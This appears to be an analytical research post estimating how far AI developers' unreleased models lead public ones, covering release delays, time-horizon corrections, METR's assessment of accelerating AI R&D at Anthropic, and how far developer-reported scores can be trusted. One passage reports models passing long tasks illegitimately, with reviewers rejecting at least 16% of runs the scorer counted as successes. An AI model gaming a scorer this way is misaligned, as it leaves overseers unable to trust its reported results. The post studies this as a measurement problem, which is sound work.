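The second row is the main concern in late 2026, because safety problems are reportedly holding up releases. If delays had grown as fast as that row assumes while the public doubling time was 3.6 months, the true doubling time would be 2.4 months. The third row is also possible. When a company releases a backlog of finished models, public progress speeds up for a while without a matching speedup in the company's internal progress.

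A change in the delay distorts the measured slope less over a longer period. Epoch's line covers about two years, so if the delay grew by four months in that time, the measured slope would be about five-sixths of the true one, and a measured 14 points a year would correspond to a true rate of roughly 17. Over a single quarter, the same change in delay could hide all progress. Between record-setting releases, the public frontier does not move and the delay grows by a month every month. The slope formula is therefore useful only with a delay averaged over several releases.

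Slower progress and a growing delay cannot be distinguished from a chart alone, because both flatten the line in the same way. Distinguishing them requires estimates of L at the start and end of the period. Too few release lags are known to make both estimates, so any correction to the slope is much less certain than a correction to the level.

If progress is accelerating, even a constant delay makes the current slope look too low, because outsiders see the rate from L months ago. Suppose the true rate on the ECI climbs evenly from 14 points a year to 28 over one year. With a four-month delay, outsiders at the end of the year see the rate from month eight, about 23. The capability gap is then 8.6 points, but someone still using the old rate of 14 would calculate 4.7. This case matters because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found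 faster recent progress on Anthropic's own index, by a factor of 1.9 according to EconoTimes.

### Gaps that a delay does not capture

So far we have assumed that the public gets the same model as the developer, only later. The released version can also be worse than the developer's, for two reasons.

A developer may release only a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, and keep the large one private. Companies often sell several versions side by side, so we can use their ECI scores to estimate how large the resulting gap could be. In July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, which scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. Had OpenAI released only Luna, the gap between its public and private models would have been 4.9 points, about four months of progress at the current rate. Had it released only Terra, the gap would have been 2.2 points, or about two months.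 GPT-5.4 Mini scored 7.2 points below GPT-5.4, a gap of six months.

This gap is easy to count twice. If L is the wait until the public can use an equally good model, a weaker release doesn't end the wait, so L already includes the gap. The extra points belong in the sum only if L is the release lag of a particular model and the released version is weaker than the one staff used. Most of the evidence for a delay of three to six months measures the wait for equal capability, so it needs no extra points for weaker releases.

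The other gap is in computing power. A model usually does better if it can reason for longer or try a problem many times, and a developer can use far more computing power to run its own model than most customers can. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer, show how much a moderate increase improves performance.

| Model | ECI, standard | ECI, Pro | Difference | Months of progress at 14 points a year |
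|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The error ranges within each pair overlap, except where Epoch fixes GPT-5's score by definition, so the apparent growth in the benefit may be partly due to chance. Customers can also buy the Pro versions, and Epoch includes them, so the public frontier leaves out only the computing power that insiders use beyond that level. Nobody has published a measurement of that extra computing power.

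For a rough upper limit, consider a developer that runs a model many times and keeps the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith et al., 2026) reports results for 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten runs of every question. Compared with the best single model, picking the best model for each question cut the error rate by 54%, and picking the best model and run for each question cut it by 82%.

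Those figures assume a perfect judge that costs nothing. Computer-checked proofs in mathematics and software with good automatic tests come close, but most work has no such judge. Failures are also correlated across attempts. On the logistic curve for a model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, ten independent attempts would raise the horizon about 21-fold, to 84 hours. That is not believable, because METR found that about a third of the tasks near a GPT-5 agent's horizon were never solved in any run, and more attempts do not help with those tasks.

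An allowance of zero to three ECI points seems reasonable for general ability, based on the Pro versions. The allowance for mathematics could need to be much larger. An internal model that solves famous open problems after thousands of attempts may be only moderately better per attempt than the model on sale.

### Errors in the measurements themselves

A time horizon is uncertain even before the correction factor of 2.2 is applied. Some errors cancel in the ratio between the internal and public frontiers. If a flaw in the tests inflates every model's horizon by the same proportion, that ratio is unchanged, but the corrected horizon in hours is still too high.

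The correction factor depends on the doubling time, which ErnestScribbler found to be far more reliable than any single horizon. For a four-month delay, changing the doubling time by 10% in either direction keeps the factor between 2.0 and 2.4.

According to a 2026 technical note from METR, the largest source of error is the choice of tasks. There were only about 230, and a different selection could often halve or double a model's estimated horizon. The published confidence intervals account for this but not for several other errors, most of which make the strongest models look better than they are.

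One source of error in the horizon estimates is the shape of the fitted curve. The logistic formula puts the chance of success on very easy tasks close to 100%, but models occasionally fail those tasks. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were strictly better. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

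Noise in the task lengths has a similar effect. METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. Guesses are also most common among the longest tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January suite had measured human times. To estimate the bias, METR added extra noise to the data, watched how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The result suggested that correcting for noise would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that the method is very uncertain.

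Leaked test questions can also inflate a score. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and a model trained on them could have an advantage. When METR recalculated the horizons without these tasks, most changed by only 5% to 10%, and some rose. The exception was Opus 4.6, which fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks happened to suit the model. Whether or not the tasks leaked, a few of them accounted for 40% of the leading model's horizon.

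Together, the last two adjustments lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, a factor of 2.2 below the published figure. That reduction exactly cancels the central upward correction for a four-month delay. The adjusted estimate is one of the lower ones in METR's note and lies just inside the published confidence interval. Even so, a forecaster who makes the upward correction without considering the downward ones will tend to overestimate the internal frontier.

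Models can also pass a task illegitimately. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring program had counted as successes, according to Metavert. Benchmark scores without such review are probably more inflated, especially on long tasks.

Choosing the maximum of several noisy scores adds a further upward bias, because the model at the top is likely to be one that was lucky. Fowler and colleagues give an approximate formula for n equally good models, each tested G times, with scores that vary by σ between runs:

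expected best score ≈ true score + σ × √(2 ln n / G)

In their own data, ignoring this effect inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. More runs shrink the bias, and more competitors increase it.

The ECI has the same problem in a mild form. On 1 September 2026, the top four models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within 1.4 points of each other. Their 90% error ranges are about three points either way. If the four were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.9 points too high on average, equal to seven weeks of progress. The actual leader was only 0.8 points above the average of the four, so a bias of that size, or about three weeks, is more plausible here. A similar bias at every record would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope.

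Test ceilings, such as the 16-hour limit of METR's January suite, make frontier capabilities look lower than they are. They hide part of the gap that the delay formula predicts, so when scores are near a test's limit, an internal score close to the public one is weak evidence that the gap is small.

Training aimed at benchmarks is the hardest error to quantify. It can happen without cheating, since exercises with checkable answers suit both training and testing. In Naam's comparison with real work, a horizon reconstructed from ECI scores for 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal tasks, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. OpenAI's estimate also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would imply. If that is right, the horizon doubles more slowly on real work than on benchmarks,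 and the same delay produces a smaller gap, so it would be a mistake to multiply OpenAI's 12 minutes by 2.2.

### A worked range

The three cases below apply the formula to a public horizon of one 40-hour working week. All values of L and d are assumptions.

| Case | Delay L | Doubling time d | Doublings missed (L/d) | Factor | Internal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 months | 4.5 months | 0.44 | 1.4 | 54 hours |
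| Central | 4 months | 3.6 months | 1.11 | 2.2 | 86 hours |
| High | 8 months | 3 months | 2.67 | 6.3 | 254 hours |

In the low case, companies release their best models soon after testing them, and the horizon grows slightly more slowly than METR's trend since 2023. The central case combines METR's latest doubling time with a delay similar to those for Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's Model 2. The high case requires safety problems to delay releases for longer than the evidence so far shows, and progress inside companies to be faster than public progress. These could well occur together, since a company whose models speed up its own research has more reason not to release them. Still, eight months is an extreme case, and the three rows are not a confidence interval.

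Uncertainty about the delay, L, affects the factor more than uncertainty about the doubling time, d. With d fixed at 3.6 months, raising L from two months to eight raises the factor from 1.5 to 4.7. With L fixed at four months, lowering d from 4.5 months to 3 raises it only from 1.9 to 2.5. The factor depends only on the ratio of L to d, so L has the larger effect because it is known less precisely. Its highest value here is four times its lowest, compared with one and a half times for d. The doubling time has a larger effect when the delay is longer. At a delay of eight months, the same change in d raises the factor from 3.4 to 6.3.

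The public horizon is about as uncertain as the correction. It could be off by a factor of two either way, a range of two doublings, while the correction's range of 1.4 to 6.3 spans 2.2 doublings. If the true public horizon were 20 hours and the low case held, the internal horizon would be 27 hours. If the true public horizon were 80 hours and the high case held, the internal horizon would be over 500 hours. Both combinations are unlikely, but a single figure such as 86 hours is falsely precise. If METR's estimate of noise in the task lengths also applied to its new suite, the central case would be only 1.3 to 1.6 times the published public figure.

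Better information about delays would narrow the range more than a better growth estimate would. If outsiders knew that the delay was between three and five months, the factor would lie between 1.8 and 2.6 at the current doubling time. If they knew that the doubling time was exactly 3.6 months, but only that the delay was between two and eight months, the factor would lie between 1.5 and 4.7.

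## Testing whether unreleased models change the trend

An analyst with the unreleased models' scores could test whether a flatter public chart reflects slower progress or longer delays before release. The analyst could fit a trend line to the public models, refit it with the unreleased models included, and compare the slopes. If the second slope is steeper, the public chart understates the speed of progress as well as its level.

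METR came closest to running this test in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Over eleven weeks, its staff reviewed Anthropic's benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

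### Anthropic's index

METR measured the trend on the AECI, Anthropic's counterpart to Epoch's ECI. The AECI combines public benchmarks with Anthropic's internal tests. Results from models evaluated on both kinds of test place the tests on one scale, as on the ECI. Anthropic can run all of these tests on an unreleased model, so the model can have an AECI score long before it appears on outside leaderboards.

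An AECI score still can't be compared with a score from Epoch AI, partly because the tests differ. When Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in spring 2026, he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (multi-step jobs that a model does with tools), while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's scores for the strongest models.

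Epoch's and Anthropic's scales also differ. Epoch fixes the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Todd was told that Anthropic had mistakenly assigned 130 to the later version, which made Anthropic's scores too high. The later version is stronger, so it is closer to GPT-5. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched that smaller gap over the same 20 points, which made the score of every model above GPT-5 too high.

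Comparing two slopes on the same index avoids the scaling problem, because multiplying every score by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the ratio of the slopes unchanged. Indexes still differ in which tests they include, so progress can speed up on an index full of coding tasks but not on one full of mathematics.

### How a bent line gives a slope ratio

To measure a change of pace, the analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint T:

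score(t) = a + b₁t, before T

score(t) = a + b₁T + b₂(t − T), from T onwards

slope ratio = b₂ / b₁

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, puts the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. With that breakpoint, the AECI rises by 15.5 points a year before it and 28.8 points a year after it. The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.86, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the rate did not change.

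The choice of breakpoint matters. Anyone who picks T after looking at the chart will tend to pick the spot where the bend looks sharpest, and even a straight trend with some noise has such a spot. Epoch AI guards against this in its own tests for acceleration by letting a formula decide whether to bend the line at all. The formula is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each extra number it has to estimate:

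BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of estimated quantities, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. The test selects the version with the lowest BIC. A bend adds two estimated quantities, the breakpoint and the second slope. With 15 models, a line with a bend has to reduce RSS by about 30% to get a lower BIC than a straight line.

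### METR's estimate

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the last year as it used to make in two.

The confidence interval does not include uncertainty about the method of analysis. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate of 15.5 points a year. That is a range of 17 to 45 points a year, and the low end is hardly a change. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on interviews and on evidence it could not publish, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised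 by a figure near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported the finding as twice the speed of a year ago, but the baseline is an average over those 19 months.

The ratio drops to 1.4 when the fit includes models from all developers. METR suggests two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then and make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then overstate their models' ability, and a trend fitted to all developers' models would reflect real progress less accurately than one fitted to Anthropic's alone.

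METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7 times, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use in their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the old speed.

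### How much the unreleased models add

1.9 is the wrong correction for unreleased models because it compares Anthropic now with Anthropic before October 2025, and much of that change is visible in models that anyone can use. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, that Anthropic's trend also steepens in late 2025 on Epoch's ordinary index, which contains no internal models. The slope there also roughly doubles, as far as the sparse data can show.

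The correction is the change in the ratio when unreleased models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic's earlier estimate of the ratio, in the system card for a Claude Haiku model, was about 1.7. Including the recent internal models raised it to about 1.9.

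Dividing 1.9 by 1.7 gives 1.12, so including the hidden models makes the recent slope about 12% steeper. If the same percentage applied to time horizons, the public doubling time of 3.6 months would shorten to 3.2 months. The factor for a four-month delay would then be 2.4 instead of 2.2.

Even that 12% is uncertain. The two estimates date from different times, and METR and Anthropic may have analyzed the data differently. The earlier figure also lies well within METR's confidence interval. A clean test would keep the date, breakpoint and set of public models the same, and change only whether the fit includes the internal models.

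Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wrote that the acceleration shows up only when the internal models are counted. Judged by the slope alone, that claim is too strong. A better reason to count the internal models is that they help show what kind of change took place. With only the public models, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, at Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate, but the internal models do not fit that pattern.

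### A single jump at Mythos

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error range, so Anthropic's ordinary product line was still on the old trend.

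Todd read the same index as showing about six months of progress in two months. But outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch's scale, roughly on trend. A reader of Todd's essay pointed out that these seemingly conflicting results rest on the same data. Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google.

The two sides were therefore comparing Mythos Preview with different trend lines. Its score was far above Anthropic's own line but unremarkable on the industry's, because Anthropic had been behind the industry's leaders. The line that Epoch AI fitted in September supports this. It passes through about 159 on 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model, so a score of 161 would be about six weeks ahead. Todd had also heard that 161 was slightly too high because of the scaling mistake. Claude Fable 5, the public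 successor, later scored 162.5, less than a point above the line on its release date.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump on Anthropic's index:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, which would keep progress accelerating.
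- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd found the first two explanations most plausible. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also treats the compute explanation as plausible, citing leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. A jump of that kind brings later progress forward, because a company cannot keep increasing its training runs that quickly, and later models should return to roughly the old pace.

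This explanation makes a prediction that later data can test. If a single jump of J points is the only change, a line that has to bend without jumping will still show a higher slope for a while. Measured from end to end, the apparent ratio is

1 + J / (b₁ × years since the breakpoint)

A jump of 5.8 points and a slope of 13.6 give a ratio of 1.85 half a year after the breakpoint. That is very close to the 1.86 in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, so in the spring a single jump could explain the whole apparent acceleration. If that jump were the only change, the ratio should have fallen to 1.43 a year after the breakpoint. METR instead got 1.9 in the autumn, with a confidence interval that starts at 1.5. To produce 1.9 after a year, a single jump would have to be about 12 points, twice what Anthropic measured. A jump alone is hard to rule out only under the analysis choices that gave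 METR its lowest ratios.

METR's bent line cannot show a jump followed by a faster pace. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* to see what other shapes would fit. One version has no trend lines. Others keep only the public models, only the Opus models, or only Anthropic's largest model family at each point (Opus first, then Mythos).

When dprkay allowed both a jump and a change in slope at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. A new model can't speed up research on the day staff first get it, so dprkay also tried starting the effect ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, which raised the ratio to 1.69. On these fits, the jump accounts for about a quarter to a third of METR's extra 0.9, and the rest is a real change in pace.

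Leaving out the Mythos models does not remove the acceleration either. In dprkay's fit, recent models outside the Mythos family improve by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two rates can't both last, because the lower line would soon cross the upper one. The faster improvement may be partly due to distillation, if Anthropic trains its smaller models to imitate Mythos. Those models would then be catching up with an existing model, and their slope would exaggerate how fast Anthropic's frontier is moving. dprkay considers this only a partial explanation, since Opus 5.5 and the unreleased Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

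| Models in the fit | Shape of the trend | Slope ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, up to Mythos Preview | bend at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* |
| Anthropic's, before the latest internal models | Anthropic's own estimate | about 1.7 | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's, released and unreleased | bend in October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| the same, with other analysis choices | various | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
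| all developers' | as in METR's comparison | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
| Anthropic's, without most Sonnet models | jump and new slope at Mythos | 1.63 | dprkay |
| the same | jump at Mythos, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 | dprkay |

METR's finding about training compute does not fully settle the question. It could mean that compute did not grow faster than before. That would rule out faster compute growth as a cause of a steeper capability trend, but one model could still have been unusually large. dprkay notes that if Mythos Preview was on the normal compute trend, Anthropic must have trained Opus 4.7 with far less compute than the trend implies, because Opus 4.7 came out later but was much weaker. That is plausible for a cheaper product line, and it would make Opus 4.7 poor evidence about the frontier.

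### Whether Anthropic was catching up

Progress across the industry sped up earlier, in 2024. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration on the ECI in April (a slope ratio of 1.9) and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the ones it gets right.

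nostalgebraist argues that this was really a change at OpenAI. Broken down by company, the ECI shows OpenAI's models speeding up in 2024 and no such change for Anthropic's. Anthropic's turn came in late 2025, and the break was about the same size. If the second break had come on top of the first, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. On this view, the simplest explanation for METR's result is that large-scale reinforcement learning paid off later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

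This would also explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. Progress in their models had already sped up during METR's baseline period, which starts in March 2024, so there was less further acceleration to measure. METR's data on time horizons also support this explanation. The doubling time for public models since 2023 was about 129 days in the spring, and METR's November update on public models by Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a speed-up of only 1.2. This somewhat understates the change because the older figure includes some of the recent fast period, and METR also changed its tasks between the two estimates.

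The catch-up theory is strongest for the start of the acceleration, where METR also suspects causes other than AI. One of the Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. The theory fits the most recent models less well. A company that is catching up should slow down as it reaches the front, but Anthropic has reached it, and the newest internal scores gave a higher ratio than the earlier estimate. nostalgebraist would answer that OpenAI's faster pace also lasted long after 2024. The scores alone can't yet show which explanation is right. METR leans towards AI as the main current cause partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot see.

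The figure of 1.4 is in one way more relevant to the true frontier than 1.9, because whichever company is ahead sets the frontier. But Anthropic presumably had no scores for its rivals' unreleased models, so even the fit with all developers would have left out any stronger model that OpenAI or Google had in-house. Nobody has published the same test for a second company.

### Dates, tuning and a handful of models

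dprkay's discussion of METR's chart mentions four unreleased models: Model 2, an early version of Model 3, Model 3 itself and Model 4. The first two add little information. Each has the same date as a public model and a score within 1.6 to 1.7 points of it, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The case against a single jump therefore leans heavily on Model 3 and Model 4.

Points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope. If the line before the breakpoint stays fixed, an error of e points in the score of a model that appeared τ months after the breakpoint changes the later slope, in points per month, by

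τe / Στ²

where the sum runs over all the models after the breakpoint. Take six models at two-month intervals, the last two of them unreleased. If both of those scores are three points too high, the slope rises by 2.2 points a year. Compared with an earlier slope of 15.5, that adds 0.14 to the ratio. Three points is an ordinary error for an index of this kind, and it would account for most of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

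Tuning could cause such an error. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks than for the tests Epoch uses. A constant amount of tuning would raise every model's score equally and leave the ratio unchanged. Tuning raises the ratio only if it has increased since October 2025, or if Anthropic's newest models benefit more from it. Tuning for internal benchmarks is compatible with METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals, because a company can neglect public leaderboards and still train its models heavily on the kinds of task it tests internally.

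Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing saturation. On the logistic curve behind the index, moving from 97% to 98% on a test takes about ten times as large a gain in capability as moving from 50% to 51%. Near the top of the scale, a single mislabelled question can therefore change the capability estimate as much as a real advance. Saturation can hide progress as easily as exaggerate it, so it widens the uncertainty in both directions. dprkay adds that benchmarks may produce straight lines because people write harder tests when models improve, and developers train for the new tests.

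The dates can bias the result more than any of this. If an analyst plots public models at their release dates and internal models at the dates Anthropic finished them, the internal models are too far to the left, and the line gets steeper even when progress is steady. With the same six models and a four-month release lag, mixing the dates inflates the ratio by 24%, so a reported 1.9 would be about 1.5 with consistent dates.

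Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the announcement. Using that earlier date for Mythos Preview, while leaving the other models at their release dates, would put it 7.4 points above Anthropic's old trend line instead of 5.8.

METR probably did not make this mistake with Model 2 and the early version of Model 3, because their dates exactly match those of public models. Two such matches would be a strange coincidence if METR had used completion dates for one group and release dates for the other. dprkay suggests that each matching pair consists of two checkpoints from the same pretraining run, which may be why METR gave both the same date. If METR used the public model's release date for both, it dated the internal version too late, which would make the acceleration look smaller than it was.

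The dates of Model 3 and Model 4 matter more, and Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings gives no rule for dating them. Mixing internal-use dates with release dates is unlikely to explain the whole result. In the six-model example, steady progress would produce a ratio of 1.9 only if the release lag were about 15 months, and the acceleration also appears among public models, which all have release dates. But the mix could easily produce the small rise from 1.7 to 1.9 that the unreleased models seem to add. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing the dates of first internal use and general release for every model on the chart, as it has in effect already done for Mythos Preview and its successor.

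## Using results that developers report

The AECI is based on Anthropic's own scores. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff worked from the company's records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models themselves. Nearly everything else outsiders know about unreleased models also comes from their developers. How far to trust this information depends on how accurate developers' figures have proved when others could check them, and on what the developers leave out.

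### The record on released models

Epoch AI checked developers' figures on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, against its own runs. It took one model from each of eight developers, in each case the best one it had tested itself. It then treated its own score as the true one and calculated

z = (reported score − Epoch's score) / standard error of Epoch's score

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have counted as a significant difference.

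| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

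No model came close to the limit, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. This is a weak test for any one model, because with a typical standard error of 2.7 points, a developer could have added five points without producing a significant result. Pooling the models is more informative. Excluding Mistral, which published no score of its own (Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed), the seven reported scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. That is consistent with no exaggeration or with an average exaggeration of up to about three points.

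All eight models were public, though, so their developers knew that anyone could repeat the test. Nobody can do that with an unreleased model. GPQA also gives developers few choices about how to run it, since its questions are short and multiple choice. Two honest testers can get very different scores on a test where a model can use tools and work for hours.

### What happened with o3

FrontierMath is one such test. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that the model could solve over 25% of the problems with "aggressive" use of computing power, while every model then available solved less than 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model and got about 10%, BusinessGhana reports. Epoch published that result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), so OpenAI's figure went unchecked for 119 days.

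Computing power is probably the main reason for the gap. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matches Epoch's, so OpenAI had seen both levels of performance before the release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3 on a different benchmark, said that every compute setting OpenAI released was smaller than the one the foundation had tested.

A different scaffold can matter as much. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved 32% of FrontierMath when prompted to use a Python tool. That figure counts only first attempts, so OpenAI did not reach it by picking the best of many answers. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that o3-mini solved only 11% with Epoch's own scaffold. Epoch thought that computing power or a different selection of problems might also have contributed to the gap, and said it lacked full insight into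 OpenAI's methods.

The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap for o3. Epoch suspected that OpenAI had used a version of the test with 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solutions. If the later version contained all 180 and o3 failed every added problem, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. To score 10%, o3 must also have failed about a third of the problems it had originally solved, for some other reason.

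OpenAI had also changed the model. ARC Prize called the public o3 a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday tasks. The public results don't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from computing power, because OpenAI changed both between December and April.

OpenAI paid for 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and that its promise not to train on them was only verbal. Training on the problems could have raised both scores, but it is a poor explanation for the gap because it would presumably have helped the released model too. OpenAI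 still has exclusive access to part of the current 338-problem version, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page.

Epoch's 10% score for o3 was the right number for customers, but OpenAI's 25% may have been closer to the true frontier, since OpenAI did have a system that could reach it. The 25% score isn't comparable with other models' scores from ordinary runs, so it is better to record the demonstrated and released versions of o3 as separate systems. In the same month as Epoch's test, Meta admitted that it too had advertised scores from a version of a model that developers could not get.

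### Mathematical results

A proof is much harder to exaggerate than a benchmark score because anyone competent can check it, and so can a computer if the proof is written in a formal language. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Mills reported for Axios that in November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased research version of Claude. These results show that a model existed that could produce such a proof at least once, but not how often it succeeds.

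Suppose a model has solved one famous problem, and we want its lowest plausible success rate per attempt, defined as the rate that gives a 5% chance of at least one success. That rate is 5% if the developer made one attempt and 0.05% if it made a hundred. The proof is the same in both cases, but a model with the lower rate would be close to useless on a similar problem without a large budget and a way to recognise a correct answer. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* illustrates the effect of repeated attempts. Epoch pooled 127 runs by various models and counted every problem that any of them had solved, which gave 165 of 290, or 57%. That figure is not the score of any one model.

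Calculating a success rate requires the number of problems attempted, which OpenAI has sometimes reported. The 722 manuscripts that it posted on 6 October 2026 contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The rate should be based on problems rather than manuscripts, because many problems had more than one manuscript, and counting manuscripts would inflate the rate to 18%. The rate of full solutions is below 9%, because the 372 problems include some with only partial progress and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error.

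*First Proof* is a smaller case with a cleaner design. Eleven mathematicians set ten research problems from their own unpublished work and allowed a week to solve them (eWeek, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*). Nobody could have trained on the answers, and OpenAI could not choose problems that suited its model. OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct (*First Proof submissions*, 2026). It had at first counted a sixth, but later accepted that this attempt was wrong. Five out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%. The rate is also for the model with human help, because OpenAI's staff interacted with it manually during the week.

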